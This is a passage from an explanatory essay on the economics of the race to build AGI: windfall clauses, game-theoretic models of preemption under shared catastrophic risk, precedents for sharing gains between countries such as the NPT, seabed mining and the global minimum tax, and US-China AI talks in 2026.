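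Some of what a winner gets can't be shared. Suppose winning also brings power or prestige worth 100. Going faster is then worth 20(1 − s) + 20, which is more than 15 even if the rivals share all the money, so they race at every value of s. They could offset this only by giving the loser more than half the money, in this case more than 62.5. A company might accept such a deal, but a government that expects the winner to dominate it militarily probably wouldn't.

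### When companies would sign

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a windfall clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams trade safety for speed. The winner donates a share τ of its prize. A second number, d, measures how much a company would rather not see the money donated. At d = 0 it values a donated dollar as much as one it keeps, and at d = 1 the donation is worth nothing to it. The clause changes the effective prize gap from e to

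e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

A smaller prize gap lets the leader be more careful. In the earlier example, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and a prize gap of 1 built AI that was 20 percent safe. If companies value a donated dollar at 75 cents, pledging 18 percent of the prize, the most that O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule would normally require, raises safety to just 23 percent. Pledging half raises it to 35 percent, and if the pledge is 84 percent, the leader takes every precaution.

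The 84 percent pledge raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.20 to 0.79, even though it gives most of the prize away, because without the clause the leader would probably have caused a disaster and received nothing. For the same reason, Bova and colleagues find that companies gain more from a clause when there are more competitors, when the prize gap is larger or when their capabilities are closer together. A leader far enough ahead to choose complete safety without a clause has nothing to gain from one and won't sign.

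It also matters when the companies decide. Bova and colleagues give an example of two companies that don't yet know which of them is ahead. Both would agree to donate the entire windfall, as long as they valued a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. If they wait until they know their positions, a leader whose AI would otherwise have a safety level of s will accept a suitable clause when

d ≤ 1/(1 + s)

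The right-hand side is never below one half, so any leader that isn't already completely safe will sign some clause if it values a donated dollar at 50 cents or more, and it can pledge less than the whole windfall. Bova and colleagues conclude that companies that sign early would rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead, though the leader might want to renegotiate.

In this design, the clause takes effect only when every competitor has signed. That protects a company from binding itself while its rivals stay free, but it also gives each company a veto, which a leader who feels secure is most likely to use. The model also assumes that a developer can make its AI completely safe by slowing down. If some dangers remain however carefully the developer works, a clause could remove the pressure to hurry without preventing a disaster.

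### Why a shared catastrophe might not deter anyone

One might expect that a sufficiently terrible catastrophe would stop the race without any sharing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that it wouldn't if the catastrophe would strike everyone. Two players each decide whether to deploy an AGI worth V. Deploying it costs I. With probability π it works, and the follower receives a share S of its value. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

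Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term for the catastrophe is the same in both lines. When a player subtracts one payoff from the other to decide whether to go first, the term disappears, however large D is. Going first is better than following when V is above

I/[(1 − 2S)π]

But the leader expects to come out ahead overall only when V is above

[I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]

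If V is between these two values, players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by doing so. *Strategic Preemption* calls this range the "suicide region".

For example, suppose AGI has an 80 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a catastrophe in which each player loses 100. Deployment costs 10, and the follower gets no share of the prize. A player then prefers to go first once AGI is worth more than 12.5, but doesn't break even until it is worth 37.5. If AGI is worth 25, going first has an expected value of −10, compared with −20 for letting the rival go first. If each player's loss were 200, the break-even point would rise to 62.5 while the other threshold stayed at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe makes the suicide region larger.

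Giving the follower a share raises the lower threshold faster than the upper one. They meet, and the region closes, when

S = (1 − π)D/[I + 2(1 − π)D]

In the example with a catastrophe costing 100, the follower's required share is 20/50, or 40 percent. At that share, both thresholds are 62.5, the point at which the two players together expect to break even. As the catastrophe's cost D grows, the required share approaches one half. Giving the follower 40 percent means putting 80 percent of the prize into an equally divided pool, far more than the 25 percent that was enough for the two rivals.

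*Strategic Preemption* suggests using a windfall clause to give the follower its share, but O'Keefe and colleagues' clause pays the public, and a rival government or company might get very little. If the donations don't benefit the follower at all, its payoff doesn't change, and a pledge raises both thresholds in the same proportion. With an 80 percent pledge, the players would still wait until AGI was worth 62.5, but the leader wouldn't break even until it was worth 187.5. Donations to the public can therefore delay the race, but only payments that benefit the follower can eliminate the suicide region.

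The catastrophe cancels out of the player's decision only because the model assumes that the rival would deploy AGI if the player didn't, and that the rival's AGI would be just as dangerous. If the rival might also hold back, or would use the extra time for testing, waiting makes a catastrophe less likely and D affects the decision again. Disagreement over these assumptions is the same as the disagreement over whether leaving AGI unbuilt is a real option.

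The risk of catastrophe also affects the decision again if each developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's, but in this case it encourages racing. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI has a 90 percent chance of working and its rival's has an 80 percent chance. With the other numbers unchanged, it wants to go first whatever AGI is worth, even if the prize is split equally. *Strategic Preemption* attributes this reasoning to Amodei, Musk and Altman, who have each justified taking part in the race partly by pointing to competitors they consider less trustworthy. Sharing the prize would not change this belief, though outside safety evaluations might.

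The paper also proposes making developers deposit money that they would forfeit if they deployed AGI without independent safety certification. Only the leader would forfeit the deposit, so it wouldn't cancel out. To eliminate the suicide region without any sharing, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to each player, which nobody could afford. A smaller deposit would still reduce the share of the prize that the follower needed.

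### How much a smaller prize might slow the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how the danger changes as the prize shrinks. In the model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Faster research leaves less time to learn how to make the AI safe. Half of the value at stake goes to the winner of a commercial contest, and the companies share the rest equally. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5 but doesn't guarantee that it wins.

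| | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The contest decides half of the value | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| The contest decides a quarter of the value | 8 percent | 49 percent |
| Being early doesn't help a company win | 0.3 percent | 12 percent |
| One rule sets the pace for all three | 0.06 percent | 6 percent |

Halving the prize removes about a third of the danger. Even when the companies gain nothing from being early, they go faster than a common rule would allow, because each counts only its own third of the losses from a catastrophe. Unlike in *Strategic Preemption*, a company that slows down makes everyone somewhat safer even if its rivals carry on, so it always gives the possible catastrophe some weight when deciding how fast to go.

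The 75 percent is an assumption Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If the danger at full speed is 25 percent instead, removing the reward for being early lowers it to about 10 percent, and the prize accounts for a smaller part of the problem. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the companies would spend half their computing power on research. The results therefore show how much a smaller prize would help if the prize is the main reason companies race, but they are not evidence that it is.

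Companies could also share their discoveries instead of their profits. In Gan's model, three companies that published every advance immediately would slow down to the pace of the common rule, since none could get ahead. Real companies publish late and withhold some results. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, which could read whatever the companies published.

### Would investors avoid companies that had signed?

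A windfall clause takes money from investors in the cases they are hoping for. If half of a company's value comes from the chance of a windfall and the clause would take 10 percent of that windfall, the company is worth 5 percent less to investors. A competitor that hasn't signed can therefore raise money more cheaply, so the clause might help the least public-spirited company win.

To address this concern, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company could meet its obligation in shares and sell new investors a class of shares with a prior claim on the windfall. This protects new investors only by weakening the promise. If a start-up signed and then sold so many exempt shares that the original ones made up 5 percent of the company, a promise to give away half of the profits would apply to only 2.5 percent of them. Bova and colleagues' rule that everyone must sign is a better answer, because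 investors would have no unsigned competitor to choose unless someone founded a new one.

### Would the winner keep its promise?

A company could try to avoid paying by moving its profits to a subsidiary or selling its AI to a firm that hadn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole corporate group, and they point out that the proceeds of a sale are profits too. They are less confident that the contract would bind a company powerful enough to bribe or threaten the people meant to enforce it. They suggest choosing courts in stable countries and giving the recipients part-ownership of the company, but admit that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

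Companies can also legally change their commitments. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profits going to its non-profit parent. O'Keefe and colleagues cited this as a precedent for a windfall clause, but OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. A windfall clause differs from a cap on investors' returns, but it would face the same pressure to be removed once investors expected profits large enough to trigger it.

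Bova and colleagues' finding that companies would stay in the agreement gives little reassurance that the winner would pay. During the race, a company stays in because the clause makes its rivals more careful. Once it has won, it no longer benefits from their care, and only the law or its reputation gives it a reason to pay. The problem is worse between countries, because a state powerful enough to dominate its rival could refuse to share. A promise to share is therefore most believable when the follower needs it least, in races where the winner won't dominate.

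Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that windfall clauses need an enforcer with power over every contestant, and none exists. He proposes a broker that helps developers trade computing power and data, charges a fee equal to the expected harm from the resulting speed-up, and spends it on safety research. Developers would join because the trades were profitable, and the broker would exclude anyone who bypassed it. As the research made AI safer, the suicide region would shrink and eventually disappear.

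The scheme speeds up the race in exchange for research meant to make it safer, so its success depends on what that research achieves. Kapelko shows that more trading doesn't help if too much of the research also makes AI more capable. The scheme also doesn't remove the need to share the prize. With the numbers used above and a follower's share of 10 percent, the region wouldn't close until AGI was 98.75 percent likely to work. If the follower got nothing, the region would never close completely.

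### Who would control the money?

A windfall clause could even make the prize larger for the people who run the companies. A chief executive who owns 2 percent of a company gets 2 out of a profit of 100. If the company must donate 28 and the executive chooses the causes, his share falls to 1.44, but he also controls a fund of 28. Competitors who dislike his politics then have more reason to beat him. In Bova and colleagues' model, the winner and the losers value the donations equally, which wouldn't be true if the winner controlled the fund.

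O'Keefe and colleagues want to prevent this by giving the money to a separate body with legal duties to the public. That helps only if the company can't staff the body with its allies. It would be safer for all the competitors to name the same recipients before the race is decided, so that those recipients get the money whoever wins. But companies in rival countries may find it harder to agree on recipients than on a percentage.

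Even a well-run fund would share only the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause leaves control of the AI with the company that built it. If rivals are racing mainly for that control, donating the profits won't stop them.

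## Sharing the gains between countries: precedents and offers

Most countries have no company that could win the race to AGI. A windfall clause might bring them some money, but only if the winner had signed one and kept its word. Their governments can also try to negotiate a share directly with the leading countries, as they have done with earlier technologies.

### What countries without frontier AI stand to lose

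A call centre in Manila earns foreign currency by answering calls from an American firm's customers. If AI takes over the calls, the Philippines loses the wages, and the savings go to the firm, its customers and its AI supplier. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI could erode many poorer countries' advantage in labour-intensive work. The American government could tax the winners to help its own displaced workers, but the Philippine government could tax few of those winners.

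Under long-standing international rules, a country can usually tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there, such as an office. An AI developer can serve Philippine customers from data centres elsewhere. The Philippine government could still charge sales tax on subscriptions, though its own citizens would pay much of it.

Countries without frontier AI may also come to depend on models that a foreign government can cut off. Open-weight models reduce this danger because nobody can take back a model that a country has already downloaded, but running a large one requires chips and reliable electricity.

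These countries would gain something too. A clinic with no specialist could ask a foreign model for advice, and imported goods might become cheaper. But the price of using AI is an obstacle. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which Dennis and colleagues calculate was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries.

### What a ten-year delay would cost

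A model of catch-up growth published in 2026 estimates how much income poorer countries could lose by adopting AI late. It treats an economy as a collection of tasks that employers shift to machines as machines get cheaper. In the model, automation takes 15 years in frontier economies, including China, and ends with growth of about 18 percent a year, a figure from work by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Poorer countries follow the same path ten years later. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay.

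A short calculation shows roughly where the fifth comes from. Suppose full automation adds 16 percentage points to annual growth. A country that starts ten years late misses ten years of growth at that rate, so its income is

e^(−10 × 0.16) ≈ 0.20

of what it could have been. With a five-year delay, the figure is about 45 percent. If AI adds only one percentage point to growth, a ten-year delay leaves income just 10 percent lower. The model values each year of faster adoption at $42.6 trillion in today's money, more than a third of the world's annual output.

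Automation is likely to reach poorer countries later. They have less of the office work that AI will probably automate first, pay higher interest when they borrow to buy machines, and often lack the reliable electricity and skilled managers needed to use them. Automation also saves less money where wages are low. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not if it replaces one in Malawi who costs $2,000. If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in the poorer country, and their cost halves every three years, the delay is 3 × log₂(10), or about ten years. Low wages would therefore protect some local jobs for a while, even as export jobs disappeared.

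Judging by past technologies, ten years seems plausible. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, but that the gap in how intensively countries use new technologies has been widening. Smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

The fifth depends on robots being able to do nearly all physical work, and most economists expect AI to add far less to growth, so it is not a forecast. If physical work still needed people, countries with many young workers could specialise in it. The model also leaves out trade, which could raise demand for poorer countries' minerals. On the other hand, the model assumes that every country eventually automates fully, although many still haven't finished adopting electricity.

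Even so, the model shows why access to AI would not be enough. A free copy of the best AI system wouldn't make robots affordable in Malawi or provide the power lines they need.

### Nuclear technology

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it offered to dispose of them, but only once international controls were working. Under the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international authority would own or control all the dangerous stages of atomic work, starting with uranium mining, and promote peaceful uses. Other countries would have to accept inspections and give up any attempt to build a bomb, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator.

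The Soviet Union objected to this sequence because it would have had to stop its programme and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. Moscow proposed banning and destroying the bombs first and setting up controls later. Each side's plan required the other to go first, and neither trusted the other enough to agree. The American plan failed, so nobody found out whether Washington would have kept its promises.

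Britain's experience after the Second World War shows that an American promise to share may not hold. British scientists had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project, and in 1944 Roosevelt secretly agreed with Churchill that the two countries would keep collaborating after the war. Most members of Congress did not know about the agreement when they passed a law in 1946 that ended the collaboration. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

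By the mid-1960s five countries had tested nuclear weapons. Three of them, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, offered other countries a bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. In return, they kept the right to use nuclear technology peacefully, with help from countries that had it, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. France and China, the other two nuclear powers, didn't join until 1992.

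Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only nine have nuclear weapons today. Many members received reactors, fuel and training. But supplier countries restricted sales of equipment that can also produce material for bombs, and some developing countries considered this a breach of the treaty's bargain. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but all five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes still have nuclear weapons. In 2008 the suppliers agreed to trade with India, which had built bombs and never signed the treaty, so forgoing nuclear weapons was no longer a condition of receiving peaceful nuclear technology. Dennis and colleagues note that the treaty made the world safer but left a lasting inequality that members increasingly resent.

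India's first nuclear test shows how sharing technology can spread danger. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but used plutonium from it in the device it exploded in 1974.

AI would be harder to share safely in this way. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing it and counting fuel rods, but when someone copies a model, nothing goes missing. The nearest equivalent to uranium is probably computing power, because large data centres are hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) examines how controls on computing power could help enforce a similar treaty for AI, by assuring governments that nobody was secretly training a dangerous model.

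### Minerals on the deep seabed

In the 1970s companies from the United States, West Germany, Japan and a few other rich countries were developing machines to collect metal-rich nodules from the ocean floor. Most countries had no such companies, but the UN General Assembly had declared in 1970 that the deep seabed was the "common heritage of mankind". The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea turned that principle into detailed rules for sharing.

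An international authority would license the mining. A company applying for a licence had to identify two sites of equal value, and the authority would choose one to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Since the applicant didn't know which site it would get, it had no reason to offer one good site and one bad one. It also had to pay fees and, if asked, sell its technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms. Governments would help finance the Enterprise's first mine. In return, other members would recognise the company's legal right to its site.

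President Reagan refused to sign the convention. His administration objected to its compulsory technology transfer, limits on production and lack of American influence over decisions. Britain and West Germany stayed out too. By the early 1990s the convention was about to take effect, but hardly any of the countries that could mine the seabed or pay for the Enterprise had joined.

In 1994 negotiators therefore agreed to weaken the rules. They dropped the compulsory technology transfer, the production limits and governments' duty to finance the Enterprise, but kept the reserved sites and the principle of sharing revenue. Germany and Britain then joined. The American government signed the new agreement, but the Senate never approved it. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law, outside the authority's system. Nobody had yet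 mined the deep seabed commercially, so there were no profits to share.

Bova and colleagues' model suggests that rivals should find it easiest to agree on sharing before they know who is ahead. The seabed negotiators started before anyone had made a profit, but everyone already knew which countries had the machines. AI is similar in that most countries already know they won't win, and they have little to offer in exchange for a share. But nobody knows whether an American or a Chinese company will reach AGI first, so those two countries might agree to insure each other.

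### Tax competition and the global minimum tax

Countries without frontier AI could share in its profits by taxing them, but companies can move to avoid a tax. In a hypothetical example, an AI company earns 100 in a country and pays 20 in tax, and moving to an equally good country with the same tax would cost it 5. If the first country adds an AI tax of 4, the company stays and the government collects 24. If it adds 10, the company leaves and the government collects nothing. If both countries add 10, the company gains nothing by moving, and the first government collects 30.

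This problem, called tax competition, helped bring the average corporate tax rate down from about 40 percent in 1980 to less than 25 percent by 2021. That year about 140 countries agreed on a 15 percent minimum tax for large multinationals. Under the agreement, a tax haven had little to gain from its low rate. If a company paid only 5 percent there, the haven could collect the missing 10 percentage points itself. If it didn't, the company's home country could, or failing that, other countries where the company operated.

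The United States, home to many of the largest multinationals, helped negotiate the deal under President Biden. Other countries expected the United States to let them apply the minimum tax to American companies, in exchange for access to the same system. Congress never adopted the rules, and Trump rejected the deal on his first day back in office. According to TTNews, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then got the other G7 countries to exempt American companies, in return for persuading Republicans in Congress to drop a "revenge tax" from a bill.

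In January 2026 the wider group of 147 countries and territories accepted the exemption. EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) explains that the exemption covers both rules that let other countries collect missing tax. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the justification was that American law already taxes these companies' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough.

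In exchange, other countries got a renewed commitment that each country's own minimum tax takes priority, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* (2026). Suppose an American AI company earns $10 billion in a country that taxes it at 5 percent. That country can still raise the rate to 15 percent and collect another $1 billion. If it keeps the rate low to attract the company, other countries can no longer collect the difference, though the American government might. Milin and Georges (2026), in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, consider this arrangement better than abandoning the minimum tax altogether. But a minimum tax on local profits is of little use to a country where the AI company has customers but reports no profits.

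A tax on sales to local customers is harder to escape, because the customers stay where they are. But the company's home government can retaliate. In June 2025 Canada cancelled a tax on the revenue of large digital companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

The United States and China also have to consider how an AI tax would affect their position in the race. If the tax drove data centres abroad, they would lose computing capacity as well as revenue. A shared minimum tax on AI would remove the advantage of moving, but the American exemption suggests that the country with the most to tax could negotiate its way out.

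### Money, computing power or access to models

Leading countries might share the gains because they think they should. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They describe the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations while women and babies died in difficult births. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt for free. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't offer a detailed plan for sharing AI, and they acknowledge an argument from basic needs loses its force once those needs are met. A claim based only on human rights might therefore entitle a poor country to medicine developed with AI, but not to an equal share of the profits.

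Money is the most flexible benefit to share because people can spend it on whatever they need. Governments could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN target of 0.7 percent of national income. Dennis and colleagues also describe an international fund that would own shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Its income would probably grow as AI displaced more workers, so it would act as a kind of insurance.

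Sharing computing power would let countries develop AI suited to their own languages and needs. Clare, Manning and Dennis suggest in a summary of their work that governments could pool computing power as European countries pool equipment for particle physics at CERN. Pooling might slow the leaders, since chips are scarce.

Access to finished models is cheaper to provide. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, though customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could also subsidise access, and those in leading countries have an incentive to do so because it wins customers for their own companies. Between 2020 and 2023, the American export bank authorised nearly $8 million of finance for foreign purchases of American AI.

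The offers so far have been small. An American partnership announced in 2024 pledged $100 million for AI in developing countries, or about two cents per person in low- and middle-income countries outside China. China has made "shared benefits" one of the principles of its AI initiative and promised help with infrastructure. Both governments also want allies and customers, so a recipient may have to accept one side's technology or support its position in international negotiations.

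Markets may make some sharing unnecessary. AI companies want more customers, prices have been falling, and people worldwide download open-weight models. But markets will do less for people who lack electricity or an internet connection, and they won't replace an exporting country's lost wages.

### Would sharing slow the race or spread the danger?

Sharing can make a country less likely to race by giving it more if it comes second. But Dennis and colleagues point out that sharing technology can also improve a lagging country's chances of winning, which may tempt it into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

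In an invented example, a country far behind the leader has a 10 percent chance of winning the race if it joins, and joining costs it 10. The winner gets 100 and a follower gets 20. Shared money raises the follower's prize to 60, and shared technology raises the lagging country's chance of winning to 30 percent.

| What the leader shares | Expected gain from joining the race | Does the country join? |
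|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 percent of 80 = 8 | No |
| Money | 10 percent of 40 = 4 | No |
| Technology | 30 percent of 80 = 24 | Yes |
| Both | 30 percent of 40 = 12 | Yes |

A leader that shared the technology would have to raise the follower's prize to about 67 to keep that country out of the race. Money and technology are less distinct in practice, because a government could buy chips with the money it received, or spend that money on hospitals and buy chips with what it saved.

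Sharing can also help people misuse AI. A government or terrorist group might use an advanced model to develop a biological weapon, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Dennis and colleagues therefore suggest letting foreign users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The developer can then refuse dangerous requests and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. But the developer's government could also threaten to cut off a country over an unrelated dispute, so the form of sharing that is safest for the leader also makes the recipient most dependent on the leader.

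Narrower help avoids part of this problem. A crop-disease detector or software that finds security flaws in hospital computers would be useful to a poor country without helping it much in the race. Power lines and internet connections are safer still, and the growth model suggests they may matter more than more chatbot subscriptions.

Several proposals would make access to AI a reward for accepting safety rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests an international organisation that would offer safe AI to countries that agreed to regulate it strictly or limit its military use. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also considers a penalty, under which members would restrict trade in AI products with states that hadn't met the required standards. Under *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), most countries would join a moratorium on the most advanced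 AI, a smaller group would do the research, and the members would share the economic gains.

These proposals resemble the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but countries would have less reason to accept them. Reactors and fuel were hard to obtain without a supplier's help, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier. A treaty organisation would have to offer something that isn't already free, such as computing power, money or a much better model, although a better model would also be more dangerous to share.

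Leaders could also abuse the bargain by restricting sales of a technology that would have spread anyway, then demanding concessions for lifting the restrictions. Poorer countries would be better protected if they helped write the rules and received benefits every year from the start, instead of relying on the winner to keep a promise after the race.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

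When President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to establish a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House said the dialogue was for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, used the same phrase in *Urgent* (2026). Neither government explained which benefits it meant.

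The two leaders dealt with trade separately, agreeing on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction. Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’* reported that China's senior trade negotiators had also held their first talks with the United States about AI. Involving trade officials could make economic gains easier to discuss, but no public account mentions an offer to share them. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Xi said the two countries' competition should be a race to catch up with each other, not a fight with a winner and a loser. That describes a race with a small prize gap, but he didn't propose a way to narrow the gap.

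Before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet.

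Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation on the safety risks of AI and said AI must remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's account covers trade separately and doesn't mention jobs, taxes or profits from AI. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The leaders may have discussed economic gains in private, but neither government has announced a plan to share them.

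Three days before the meeting, the American government tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The same week, Trump suggested that Nvidia might be able to sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. This was the closest either government came in public that month to offering to share computing power. China would have to pay for the chips, and American developers would already be using better ones by then.
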